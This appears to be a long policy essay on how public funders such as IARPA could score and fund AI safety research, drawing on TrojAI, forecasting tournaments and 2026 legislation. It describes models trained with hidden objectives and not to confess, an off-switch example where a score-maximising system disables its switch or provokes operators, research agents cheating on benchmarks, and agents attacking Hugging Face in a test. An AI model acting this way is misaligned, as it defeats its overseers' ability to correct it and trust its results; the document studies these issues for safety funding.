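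When failures are accidental, evaluators can run far fewer trials by testing where they expect trouble. Suppose a system can fail only in a situation that makes up one in every thousand uses. If evaluators can create that situation directly, 3,000 trials without a failure rule out a failure rate above one in a thousand in that situation, or one in a million overall. Testing ordinary uses would take three million trials to show the same thing. But the 3,000 trials don't test whether the system is safe in every other situation. Someone has to inspect the system's design or its past failures and decide whether there is good enough reason to believe that it is.

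### Planting the flaw first

Evaluators can learn how much a method misses by testing it on models with known flaws. TrojAI did this with triggers, and Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, did it with a hidden objective. They first taught a language model about errors in the automatic graders that developers use in training, then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited errors it hadn't practised on, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim of pleasing the grader. Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three found the hidden objective, using the training data, the model's internals and attempts to provoke the behaviour. The fourth, which had access to neither the internals nor the training data, did not find it.

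A test with one model and four teams is only a demonstration and can't give a dependable success rate. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into something much closer to an IARPA challenge round. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing the regulation of AI. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess.

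An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and another AI model judged whether any of them was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of its investigations with ordinary conversation and 58.0 percent with the best tool, which used a helper model to write many different pieces of text for the target model to continue. Tools that examined the model's internals did less well overall, and one that was supposed to make the model more honest reduced the success rate to 22.3 percent. Some tools produced good evidence when the researchers tested them alone, but the agent overlooked that evidence or drew the wrong conclusion from it. Scoring each tool separately would not have shown a funder that these tools didn't help the agent.

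The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, it succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents. The tool helped only a little on models that had learned it from conversations, and hardly at all when those models had been trained more strongly not to confess. As with TrojAI's probes, a less varied test would have made a hard problem look nearly solved.

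AuditBench is also easier than a real audit. Every model has a planted behaviour and the agent knows it, so the headline figure doesn't measure how often the agent would report one in a clean model. The agent gets ten guesses when there are only 14 behaviours, although it doesn't have the list. And the same researchers built the models and the tools, whereas TrojAI separated evaluators from performers. A public program could fix all of this by adding clean models, penalising false positives, and having a separate team plant some behaviours by a method the performers had never seen. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) extends the format to models that deliberately underperform, and a funder would need the same precautions there.

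Planted flaws can also help estimate how many unplanted ones remain. Suppose auditors find 40 of 100 planted flaws in a system and ten unplanted ones. If both kinds are equally hard to find, the auditors have also found about 40 percent of the unplanted flaws, so the system had about 25 and 15 remain. But if the planted flaws were easier to find, as those learned from documents were in AuditBench, more than 15 will remain.

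A planted aim may still be easier to find than one that arose by accident. Marks and colleagues came closer than most to an accidental aim by letting the model generalise from its training. Evaluators could go further by creating conditions in which unwanted aims might develop, without specifying those aims, but they would then no longer know for certain which aims the model had, and the test would be harder to score. Evaluators can also plant only behaviours that somebody has thought of and can describe, and a model's most dangerous aim may not be among them.

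## Funding safety research that has no score yet

TrojAI's evaluators could plant trojans because they knew what a trojan was. For some of the problems that most worry AI safety researchers, nobody can yet describe the failure precisely enough to plant it. An agency that wants to fund work on these problems, rather than leave it to others, needs a way other than scores to decide who gets the money and when to stop funding them.

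### Work that nobody can grade

People should be able to correct an AI system, for example by retraining it or switching it off. Researchers call a system that accepts correction "corrigible", but acceptance is hard to define. Suppose a system maximizes its expected score, which is 10 for finishing its task and 0 for being switched off, and there is a 10 percent chance that its operators will press the off switch. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If disabling the switch lowers its score by 0.5, it gets 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 by doing so, and it therefore disables the switch.

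The designers could make the system value being switched off at 10 as well. It would then gain nothing from either disabling the switch or keeping it working, so if the switch breaks and repairing it takes any effort, the system will leave it broken. If the designers raise the value of being switched off to 11, the system does best by provoking its operators into pressing the switch. A real system might also hide bad news so that nobody wants to correct the system, or start a copy of itself elsewhere. Researchers would like a definition that rules out all of these behaviors, or a proof that no such definition is possible.

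Predictions of new kinds of failure are hard to grade because the systems they concern don't exist yet. Someone might have warned in 2024 that AI agents would one day work together to attack a company like Hugging Face. A funder would have had no such agents to test the warning on, and would probably have received many other warnings that never came true.

Researchers in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, have models to experiment on but no agreed test of a good explanation. In 2025, Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder then called Open Philanthropy, invited proposals for technical safety research. According to its *Request for Proposals*, there were few known cases in which interpretability beat methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs. The funder offered to pay for benchmarks of tasks that a good interpretability method should be able to solve.

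### Where the Heilmeier questions run out

IARPA borrowed its checklist for new programs from DARPA's *The Heilmeier Catechism*, eight questions devised by George Heilmeier, a former DARPA director. A program to define corrigibility might answer them like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What are you trying to do? | Define what it means for an AI system to let people correct it, and find out whether anyone could build one |
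| How do people do it today, and what are the limits? | Developers train models to obey and test whether they do, but a model may obey only while it is weak or thinks someone is watching |
| What is new, and why would it succeed? | The definition would cover a system's incentives as well as its behaviour; nobody knows whether such a definition exists |
| Who cares? | Anyone who may need to switch off a capable system that resists |
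| What are the risks? | The definition may have a gap that nobody notices, or developers may be unable to build a system that meets it |
| What will it cost? | Perhaps $3 million a year for ten researchers, for an unknown number of years |
| How long will it take? | Unknown |
| What are the midterm and final "exams"? | None agreed |

Proposals for safety research that has no score yet have a better answer to "Who cares?" than most programs do. The questions about cost and time are harder, because nobody can estimate either without knowing what would count as finishing.

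A program manager could still build a midterm exam. A separate team would write a set of awkward cases, such as the broken switch and the provoked operators, and keep some of them hidden, which is close to what TrojAI did with hidden models. A proposed definition would have to give the right answer in each case. A definition that failed would clearly need more work, but one that passed might still fail in cases the team hadn't thought of. The rule of three doesn't apply, because the cases aren't a random sample of the situations a future system will face. A convincing final exam would require giving a capable system a real opportunity to resist correction, which would be dangerous.

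### How speech recognition got a score

Problems often look unmeasurable until someone pays to measure them. Speech recognition had a poor reputation in 1969, when John Pierce of Bell Labs published a scathing letter that hurt the field's funding. DARPA supported some work until the mid-1970s and then stopped for about ten years. Laboratories tested their systems on their own private recordings, so nobody could compare the results.

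DARPA returned to speech recognition around 1986, and the linguist Mark Liberman credits much of the revival to programs that Charles Wayne managed there. These programs used a common task, in which every team received the same recordings and transcripts to learn from, and an outside evaluator, usually NIST, tested the systems on recordings the teams had never heard. The main measure was the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words the speaker said. If someone says "show me the morning flights from Boston to Denver", and the system writes "mourning" for "morning" and leaves out "to", it makes two errors in nine words, or 22 percent.

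According to the abstract of a 2011 talk at AAAS, a large American science conference, the arrangement began as a guard against fraud. It turned out to be very good at helping researchers communicate, because they could see exactly how much a rival's idea had improved the result. It also made the field easier to enter.

DARPA was able to score speech recognition partly because it accepted an easier problem. In its early programs, people read text aloud on restricted subjects, with vocabularies of 1,000 to 64,000 words. This was far from ordinary conversation, but a funder could measure progress on it and then make the task harder.

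### Making political judgment scorable

Forecasting world events looked a worse candidate, because each event happens only once. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) notes that many people have doubted whether probabilities can apply to unique events. Analysts also preferred words to numbers. In 1961, the US joint chiefs of staff thought the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had about a 30 percent chance of success, and told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance". He apparently thought this meant better odds. Nobody can score a forecast of "a fair chance", since it is compatible with either outcome.

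ACE solved this by asking for numerical probabilities on questions with a deadline and a clear answer, such as whether the Italian prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi, would leave office before 1 January 2012. According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, IARPA let teams use any mix of strategies they thought would win.

IARPA used the Brier score, as TrojAI later did, but in a version that adds the squared errors for both outcomes. It therefore runs from 0, which is perfect, to 2. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 90 percent chance and another gives it 60 percent:

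| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 | (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62 |
| 60% | (0.6 − 1)² + (0.4 − 0)² = 0.32 | (0.6 − 0)² + (0.4 − 1)² = 0.72 |

If events of this kind happen nine times in ten, the bolder forecaster averages 0.18 and the cautious one 0.36. If they happen six times in ten, the bolder forecaster averages 0.66 and the cautious one does better with the lower score of 0.48. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, so they have no reason to exaggerate or hedge.

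The Good Judgment team also used the tournament to run experiments. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar et al., 2014) describes the first two years, which covered 199 questions. The team randomly assigned forecasters to receive training or none, and to work alone or in a team. A training module of about 45 minutes improved accuracy for the whole year, and teams were more accurate than individuals. The top 2 percent of the first year's forecasters were put into elite teams and called superforecasters. On questions open for at least a month, the superforecasters' average score in the first week was 0.25, slightly better than the 0.26 that untrained people working alone scored in the last week, when they had far more information.

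*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the winning team's best method for combining forecasts beat the simple average of its own forecasters who had no training and worked alone by 60 percent, and beat the other research teams by 40 percent. The team calculated both figures itself. In their second year, the superforecasters also beat IARPA's fourth-year target, so IARPA had been too pessimistic about a problem that many people thought nobody could measure.

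Even here the score didn't capture everything of value. Tetlock and colleagues warn that a tournament's winner may not add the most to knowledge. One losing team, for example, found a way to distinguish forecasters who contributed to a group from free riders. A safety program that drops its weaker teams, as IARPA does, should at least pay them to write up what they learned.

### When the answer comes too late

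Evaluators of speech systems have the transcript before the test begins. ACE's forecasting questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* reports that they typically resolved within a year. A claim that some future AI system will resist correction has no set date for resolution. It may be settled only when the system resists, and by then a better forecast is of little use.

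ACE also shows that a single question is a poor test of a forecasting method. In September 2011, forecasters had to estimate the chance that government forces would be involved in a deadly confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20 percent, roughly the usual rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as time passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Mellers and colleagues report that trained teams averaged a score of 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone (lower is better). If that had been the only question, IARPA would have picked the wrong method. Claims about the first AI system capable of escaping human control may have the same problem, because there may be only one event to test them against.

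Forecasting could partly make up for the lack of a score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) suggests training a model to predict the failures of one generation of AI from what people knew about the previous generation. A funder could run the same exercise with human teams. Before a developer released a model, each team would estimate the probability that the model would show each of, say, 50 kinds of behaviour in agreed tests. The test results would arrive within months, and after a few releases the funder would have some evidence about which teams understood how models change.

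Fifty answers about one model are much less informative than fifty separate events, because one surprise in its training could affect many of the answers. A behaviour the model hid would count as absent. Skill at predicting systems people can control may also not carry over to systems they can't. Still, this approach would allow part of an unscored problem to be scored at modest cost, and a funder should try it before concluding that the problem can't be measured.

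### Telling slow work from failed work

If a program to define corrigibility has published 20 papers after five years and found no definition, it may be halfway to one or it may be stuck. The researchers are best placed to know, but their jobs depend on the program continuing. A funder of conceptual work should probably expect its projects to fail at least as often as IARPA's, but would find it much harder to tell which ones to stop.

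A program that funds research it can't yet score could mistake a failure for a success. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that if AI agents did the research needed to make their successors safe, the results could look compelling and still contain errors that neither the agents nor the people checking them notice. This could happen even if no agent was trying to sabotage the work. Some alignment research tasks are vaguely specified and hard to supervise, and on these, agents and people may all make the same mistake. People would then be confident in an unsafe system, which would do more harm than a program admitting it had found nothing.

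This is a good reason to want a score wherever a decent one is possible, but not to fund only scored work, since a bad score can create the same false confidence, as Goodhart's law predicts.

### Automated researchers on ten scored problems

The balance between scored and unscored work may be changing, because AI agents have become good at improving scores. Chen and colleagues chose ten model failures that have public benchmarks, including flattery, deception and revealing private information. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours devising training methods to remove it from a small open model. The agents read one another's results and tried again. Each method trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

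The agents had three to five benchmarks to improve for each failure. For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much a method closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, then took the geometric mean across benchmarks. A method that closed 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 60 percent but a geometric mean of zero. This stopped agents from scoring well while neglecting a benchmark. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly reduced general ability, and kept one benchmark hidden.

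For all ten failures, the leading method improved the model's result on the hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size, and improved nearly all results in an audit that used simulated conversations to provoke bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each researcher had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which the researchers submitted ideas, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated it. Starting the agents with a human idea didn't improve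 their results, but all the agents had already read the human literature.

The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, they resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. But the monitor that looked for cheating was itself Claude Opus 4.8, and it may have missed some.

In a further trial, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours creating roughly 2,400 training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 percent on the conversational audit, against 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. That is impressive for so few examples, but in this trial Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the audit score directly, so the audit was no longer an independent test. Two of the three authors were also at Anthropic or in its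 fellowship program, and the company has an interest in showing that its models can do this work.

### What cheap progress leaves for public money

Chen and colleagues estimate that running an agent costs about $4 an hour, excluding graphics processors. At that rate, five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 Chen and colleagues would pay a human researcher for eight hours. If these results hold for larger models and harder failures, a government that pays several university teams for years to raise the same scores will waste most of its money.

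Building tests becomes more valuable when agents do the research. The agents' methods didn't generalise when they had only one benchmark to improve, so the researchers' choice of several different benchmarks was essential to the result. Agents that try 150 methods will also quickly make a hidden test unreliable if they can see their scores on it, so the funder will need to keep replacing it. A safety program with access to good automated researchers might sensibly spend more than half its budget on testing, compared with about a quarter at IARPA.

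The agents can't do much about a failure that has no benchmark. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may be new, or too minor in today's models for anyone to have measured them, but could become dangerous in later models. Others may appear only when an agent works for days, which makes each experiment slow and expensive. Automated research could therefore quickly improve the measured part of safety without improving the rest, and a leaderboard would show only the improvement.

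For the next few years, most of the money is probably better spent on choosing problems and building tests for them, because each good test gives cheap automated labour something useful to do. Companies will pay for some of these tests themselves, since models that flatter users or leak private data annoy their customers, but they have much less reason to pay someone to work out what corrigibility means. A public funder should therefore set aside a fixed share for unscored work, so that it doesn't have to compete with scored projects, which will always have more impressive results to show.

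### Other ways to judge research

Mathematical proof comes closest to a score. In the off-switch example, anyone can prove that a system that values both outcomes at 10 will never give up any value to disable the switch. Software can check much longer proofs, so reviewers can spend their time on what a theorem assumes and leaves out. The off-switch theorem, for example, is only about disabling a working switch, so its proof is correct but doesn't help with the broken one.

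Experimental work needs replication. If an interpretability team claims that one part of a model detects lies, a second team could use that claim to predict what disabling the part will do, then disable it and check. A funder can afford replication if it is selective. Repeating one project in five at half the original cost would add 10 percent to the budget. The second team should use different methods where possible, because otherwise it may repeat the first team's mistake and appear to confirm the result.

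For conceptual work, a funder mostly has to rely on expert panels, which are better than nothing but may help less than their members think. Suppose one proposal in ten would lead to something useful, and a panel approves 60 percent of those and 30 percent of the others. Out of 100 proposals, it will approve six good ones and 27 bad ones, so 18 percent of its grants will succeed. Requiring approval from a second, independent panel would raise this to 31 percent but reject almost two thirds of the good proposals. Two panels won't be independent if their experts share the same training and friends.

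Open Philanthropy's call shows how a funder can support such research at scale. It expected to spend about $40 million in five months. By Matheny's 2017 figures, a typical unclassified IARPA program might cost that much over four years. Applicants began with a 300-word summary and could expect a reply within two weeks. For a small grant, a fuller proposal and a short video call would usually be enough, while larger grants required more discussion. Most grants would be between $50,000 and $5 million. Applying was quick and took little work, but the call set no common test for the finished research.

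Even without IARPA's rules, Open Philanthropy leaned towards problems that are easier to test. Of its 21 research areas, it was especially keen on several in which one team tries to break another's safeguards. It set a high bar for conceptual research on AI risk and for new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems, and advised applicants who could work on something else to do so. It may have worried that strong proposals in these areas are hard to tell from weak ones, though theoretical work on how models generalise faced no such bar. Open Philanthropy also admitted that its list favoured subjects its evaluators knew, a bias that any panel is likely to share.

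Small exploratory grants make a panel's mistakes less damaging. The money for one $5 million grant would pay for 100 grants of $50,000. If each had an independent 2 percent chance of leading to a promising approach, the chance of at least one success would be 87 percent. The funder would still have to recognise the success, but it could judge completed work instead of a proposal.

Prizes pay only for results. They work well when nobody can predict who will solve a problem but a correct answer, such as a proof or a counterexample, is easy to recognise. But they exclude people who can't afford to work unpaid. A modest prize for each new counterexample to a published definition of corrigibility would avoid much of this problem, since finding a good one may take days rather than years. The funder could keep the winning counterexamples secret until it had tested the next definition on them, gradually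 building the interim test that the program lacked.

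## How intelligence customers and program deadlines shape the research

An IARPA program manager needs a problem on which progress can be scored, and also has to find intelligence agencies that want the result. The program has to finish on a set date, even if the problem remains unsolved. The need for customers and the fixed deadline both affect which safety research IARPA funds. Both requirements became stricter in August 2025, when IARPA's parent office told it to concentrate on near-term needs.

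### Open research and secret use

TrojAI's leaderboard, its final report and many of its models are public, but what the intelligence agencies did with its detectors is largely unknown, including whether they ever used them to scan the models they bought.

A funder therefore can't count adoption as evidence that the research was useful, and researchers don't learn from real use. An agency might find that most of a detector's alarms were false because few of the models it bought had trojans. It could tell the program manager privately, and the manager could make trojans rarer in the next round without explaining why. IARPA invites agencies to its program reviews, where they could pass on such lessons. But about half of the models TrojAI's evaluators built had trojans, so if anyone did pass this one on, it had little effect on the tests.

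### What a classified customer can add

Researchers are less likely to solve a problem nobody has when they have a customer with a definite need. For example, government partners kept requesting data from Babel, IARPA's program on neglected languages, after it had closed.

Intelligence agencies may also know how attackers behave. Suppose detector A finds 95 percent of trojans triggered by a patch on an image and 40 percent of those triggered by a natural feature, such as snow. Detector B finds 80 percent and 70 percent. On a test with equal numbers of each, B finds 75 percent overall and A finds 67.5 percent. But if an agency knows that nine out of ten real attackers use patches, it should choose A, which would find 89.5 percent of their trojans, while B would find 79 percent. Evaluators could give patches more weight in the scoring, but publishing the weights would show attackers what the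 agency knew. To avoid this, evaluators could publish the equally weighted score and share the adjusted score only with the agencies.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill that the committee sent to the full Senate in May, would set up a three-year pilot for sharing this kind of knowledge. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect government systems, would give AI developers threat information, which could include signs that a foreign government had sabotaged a model's training data. The NSA could remove details that would reveal its sources, or give the full version to company staff with security clearances.

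A classified customer can also provide somewhere secure to test dangerous capabilities. Under the same bill, the NSA's AI Security Center would offer outside researchers a subsidised test-bed for examining companies' models before release, with the companies' consent. This would be a real gain over TrojAI, which never had commercial models to work on. A secure site has also looked more attractive since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. But a building designed to keep spies out won't necessarily contain an AI agent, which starts inside with permission to run code.

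### What secrecy costs

When an AI system fails inside an intelligence agency, other users of similar models may never hear about it. The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill would make the Director of National Intelligence report to Congress about twice a year on new uses of AI that the agencies were considering. The reports would cover which tests were still needed and whether the agencies had money for them. All of the reports would be classified, so a hospital considering the same model as an agency would not learn that the agency hadn't fully tested it.

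Agencies may also want to keep a flaw secret so they can exploit it in someone else's system. Under the US government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process, agencies decide together whether to tell a product's maker about a flaw. Secrecy can lead to harm, as in the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which disrupted British hospitals. The attack exploited a flaw in Windows, and Microsoft said the attackers' method came from tools stolen from the NSA. The Senate bill would give the NSA 90 days to determine whether the process can handle flaws in AI systems, including poisoned training data and ways around a model's safety training. The NSA would also have to consider whether reporting these flaws would overwhelm companies with notifications.

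An IARPA program that discovered how to plant an undetectable trojan would face the same conflict. Defenders everywhere would want to know the method, but some of IARPA's customers might prefer to keep it secret. TrojAI mostly avoided this conflict by forbidding its performers to develop attacks that evade detection.

Secrecy also limits who can use a result. In the proposed NSA pilot, a company would need the NSA's agreement to share what it learned with anyone except other eligible companies and the intelligence agencies. Only American developers and operators that supply the intelligence agencies or the Defense Department could take part. A university building a public test for trojans would get nothing directly from the pilot. The test-bed would be more open, with limits on publication only where necessary to protect classified or proprietary information. But a company might claim that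 a weakness in its model was proprietary, and the NSA would write the rules for deciding whether it was.

Foreign governments and companies have their own reasons to be wary. In 2013, newspapers reported from leaked documents that the NSA had planted a weakness in a random-number generator that NIST had published as a standard. NIST advised against using the generator and later withdrew it. NIST also ran TrojAI's tests. Nothing suggests that an intelligence agency interfered with those tests, and outsiders can check the models that NIST has released. But a European developer that gave IARPA its model's weights would be giving them to a program whose customers spy on foreigners.

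Foreign participation may also become harder. Much of IARPA's research has been open to foreign researchers. *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (Vance, 2026) describes a House version of the bill that would deny intelligence funding to universities with certain ties to China. If the rule covered IARPA's grants and contracts, some capable teams could no longer apply.

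### What the agencies wanted in 2026

IARPA's new programs provide some evidence of whether its customers want safety research. IARPA (2026) released five on 29 April, and Smith describes what each is supposed to produce:

| Program | Intended result |
|---|---|
| ARCADE | An AI assistant that reads schematics and datasheets and helps engineers design electrical circuits |
| COSMIC | Models of places built from commercial remote-sensing and open-source location data, with an AI agent that answers intelligence questions |
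| DECIPHER | A tool that detects slang, jargon and coded language, defines it and follows changes in its meaning |
| LocUS | A way to work out where someone filmed a video from its sounds and images |
| MOVES | Video analysis that helps assess neurological conditions remotely |

All five programs apply AI to a task, and none focuses mainly on whether the AI is safe. COSMIC adds to the need for safety research, because an analyst who asks its agent about a missile site will want to know how often the agent makes one up. IARPA could penalise invented answers when it scores the program. LocUS should be easier to score, because IARPA could measure the distance between its answer and the true location. But neither IARPA's announcement nor Smith's article explains how IARPA will test any of the programs or mentions an independent evaluator.

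IARPA's Solutions Marketplace is evidence to the contrary. *How the IARPA Solutions Marketplace Will Change Acquisition* (Host, 2026) lists a special focus on cyber and AI security first among the marketplace's four main features. Companies can submit products or proposals until 31 July 2027, and IARPA collects them every month. Government buyers can then browse submissions that have already passed a review and move towards a contract without starting the process again. One submission could lead to contracts with several agencies.

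The marketplace suggests that agencies want to protect their AI, but mainly with technology that is ready or nearly ready to buy. It could also be a good way to get the detectors that TrojAI's teams developed into use. The value of the review depends on what the reviewers check. A company may test its detector only on models it made itself, then claim that it finds 95 percent of trojans. TrojAI's evaluators had a way to check such a claim by testing the detector on hidden models, but they would need to build new ones because NIST has published so many of the old ones.

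The heads of the agencies mostly want to move faster. According to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026), President Trump ordered them in June to speed up their purchases of AI. CIA Director John Ratcliffe said, "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach," and promised to experiment and correct mistakes along the way. A customer in a hurry may still pay for a quick scan that lets it buy a model sooner, but it has less reason to pay for research that might show it should wait.

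In 2026, the clearest requests for safety research came from Congress, which oversees the agencies. The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill would require IARPA to run two research campaigns. The first would examine how the agencies' own use of AI could lead to accidental escalation with another country, for example if a system mistook civilians for a target and nobody had time to check. IARPA would simulate some of these situations and look for remedies. The second would examine what happens when a hostile AI system interacts directly with the agencies' systems, partly through demonstrations with advanced models in an isolated environment.

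These are serious safety problems, and a funder without intelligence customers might never have chosen the first. But the bill would only require IARPA to brief the congressional intelligence committees and the agencies on its findings, not to publish them. Other governments could also trigger an accidental escalation, so some of the findings would be more useful if those governments had them too.

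This suggests that intelligence customers, and the lawmakers who oversee them, will support work on sabotage, hostile AI and errors in their own systems. It is much less clear which agency would sponsor a definition of corrigibility, because its benefits would go to everyone and no agency could use it by next year.

### How TrojAI's timetable met language models

IARPA announced TrojAI in 2019, ran the first round in 2020 and extended the program in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Meta released the weights of LLaMA the following February. TrojAI's first language-model round came 14 months later, in April 2024, and its last language-model datasets date from that October. The final report appeared in January 2026. TrojAI therefore produced its datasets on language models, the kind of model that customers now care about most, within six months of a program that lasted about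 six years.

Fourteen months was reasonable, because the evaluators had to decide what a trojan in a chatbot was, plant some, and check that they worked. TrojAI could respond that quickly because it already had researchers, evaluators and a test server. A new program would probably have taken longer, because IARPA would first have had to find customers, invite proposals and choose teams.

Reese and colleagues remark that the program felt as if it was ending too soon. They have an obvious interest in its continuing, but the remark is fair because agencies now want to use AI agents, which the program barely covered.

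The deadline also had advantages. Without it, some teams might still be improving their traffic-sign detectors. A fixed end date also lets a manager move money to a more urgent problem without proving that anyone has failed. But the parts of a program don't all have to end at once. By Matheny's 2017 figures, two more years of TrojAI would have cost roughly $20 million, while keeping only its evaluators would have cost about $5 million. The evaluators could have built new models each year and run the existing detectors on them to see how quickly the detectors became obsolete. New detectors would have been harder to get, since few outsiders took part when the program didn't pay them.

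### Whether faster contracts would help

The five new programs belong to IARPA's Emerging Technology Accelerator, which uses "other transaction" agreements. These free the government from many of its usual purchasing rules. Smith reports that the agreements are meant to speed up awards, attract companies that don't usually work for the government, and let developers build and revise prototypes quickly.

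So far, IARPA has been no faster at the first stage. It introduced the programs to bidders in January 2026 and released them on 29 April, at least 12 weeks later. In 2010, it issued the formal call for proposals for ACE, its forecasting tournament, six weeks after the bidders' meeting. Any time saved will have to come from choosing the winners and signing the agreements faster.

Faster contracts wouldn't have helped TrojAI start on language models much sooner, because the program had to wait for a company to release suitable weights and then for its evaluators to build the test. They would be more useful for starting a successor, such as a program on AI agents, before the evaluators moved to other jobs.

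The agreements may also favour products over research, because they pay for prototypes. A trojan detector is clearly a prototype, but a finding that no detector can catch a certain kind of trojan isn't, even though the finding might save a buyer more money. A project can qualify if non-federal sources, such as companies, pay at least a third of its cost, and this also favours products. A company will usually contribute only if it expects to earn the money back, which is easier with a detector it can sell than with test data it has to give away.

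However, a project can qualify without sharing the cost if a non-profit research institution, or a company that isn't a traditional defence contractor, plays a significant part. It can also qualify if all its significant participants outside the federal government are small businesses or non-traditional contractors. A university laboratory could therefore still take part, and IARPA could ask for a well-built set of hidden test models as the prototype. IARPA's choice of what to buy with its first five programs is better evidence of a preference for products than the type of contract is.

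The two research campaigns in the Senate bill have much tighter deadlines. After the bill became law, IARPA would have 90 days to start each campaign and 180 days to brief Congress, or 30 days from finishing the campaign if that came sooner. If a campaign began on the last permitted day, IARPA would have 90 days before the briefing. ACE's bidders had seven weeks just to write their proposals, so there would be no time for a tournament with competing teams and a hidden test. IARPA could report early findings and continue the research, but it would probably have to use existing staff and contractors. A few months may be enough to find alarming examples of AI systems interacting badly, but it isn't enough to establish how often they do so or whether a remedy works on new cases.

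### Cuts at the parent office

IARPA doesn't fully control its priorities. In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced a reorganisation that would cut the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) by nearly half. In its *Fact Sheet*, ODNI promised savings of at least $700 million a year and reported that more than 500 staff had already gone. Gabbard also directed IARPA to invest in near-term solutions "rather than investing in long-term concepts that may or may not be relevant".

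The order is partly sensible, since an intelligence budget is poorly spent on research that no agency ever uses. But it is badly suited to a threat that is still developing. In 2019, a trojan in a purchased AI model might well have looked like a long-term concept. If IARPA had waited until the problem was urgent, its customers would now have far fewer detectors to choose from.

ODNI gives no savings figure for IARPA, so it is hard to tell how much money the agency lost, if any. ODNI does give separate figures for four of its other units, which add up to about $86 million, or an eighth of the total. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the administration asked for $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program in fiscal year 2027, but IARPA's share is secret. A university deciding whether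 to build a research group around IARPA's programs therefore can't find out whether the agency's budget is rising or falling.

Leadership changes add to the uncertainty. Strout (2019) reported in *Meet IARPA's new director* that Stacey Dixon had left IARPA that summer to become deputy director of another intelligence agency, and that Catherine Marsh would replace her. IARPA announced TrojAI the same year. By April 2026, the director was Russell Miller, who wanted IARPA to be the agencies' "front door" for new technology. TrojAI survived these changes, so a new director doesn't necessarily end a program. Gabbard's order is a bigger risk because it applies to everything IARPA might start.

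A new national intelligence director could also reverse it. Gabbard was still in office when IARPA released the five programs in April, but by 15 July the Senate was holding a confirmation hearing for Jay Clayton. A five-year safety program at IARPA is likely to outlast the official who approves it.

Congress could give IARPA some protection, and its bills for 2027 are mildly encouraging. The Senate version would close the Intelligence Community Innovation Unit and several other bodies, but it would keep IARPA and give it the two research campaigns. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved its own version on 20 July, with what its chairman called a "particularly strong focus on the global AI race". A director would find it harder to drop a legal duty to study AI risks than a program the agency had chosen itself. But the Senate bill makes both campaigns subject to available funding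 and provides no separate sum for them, so IARPA might have to cut something else to pay for them.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, Trump put Clayton, who heads IARPA's parent office, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", making him one of the most important people in American AI policy. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the task force will consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious organisations, among others. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Clayton would now lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy.

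The Force has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play in regulating AI, according to *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet RedState. At its first meeting, in mid-October, the Force asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to study three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of AI models. A year earlier, ODNI had announced cuts to its own centres for cyber threats and biosecurity, saying that other bodies already did much of their work.

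IARPA has no announced role in the Force, although "model control" is close to the problems that TrojAI's evaluators learned to test. If the 120 days run from the announcement, they end in early February 2027, which leaves no time for new scored research. The Force could use existing results, such as TrojAI's evidence that detectors often fail on new kinds of models, and recommend longer programs to follow.

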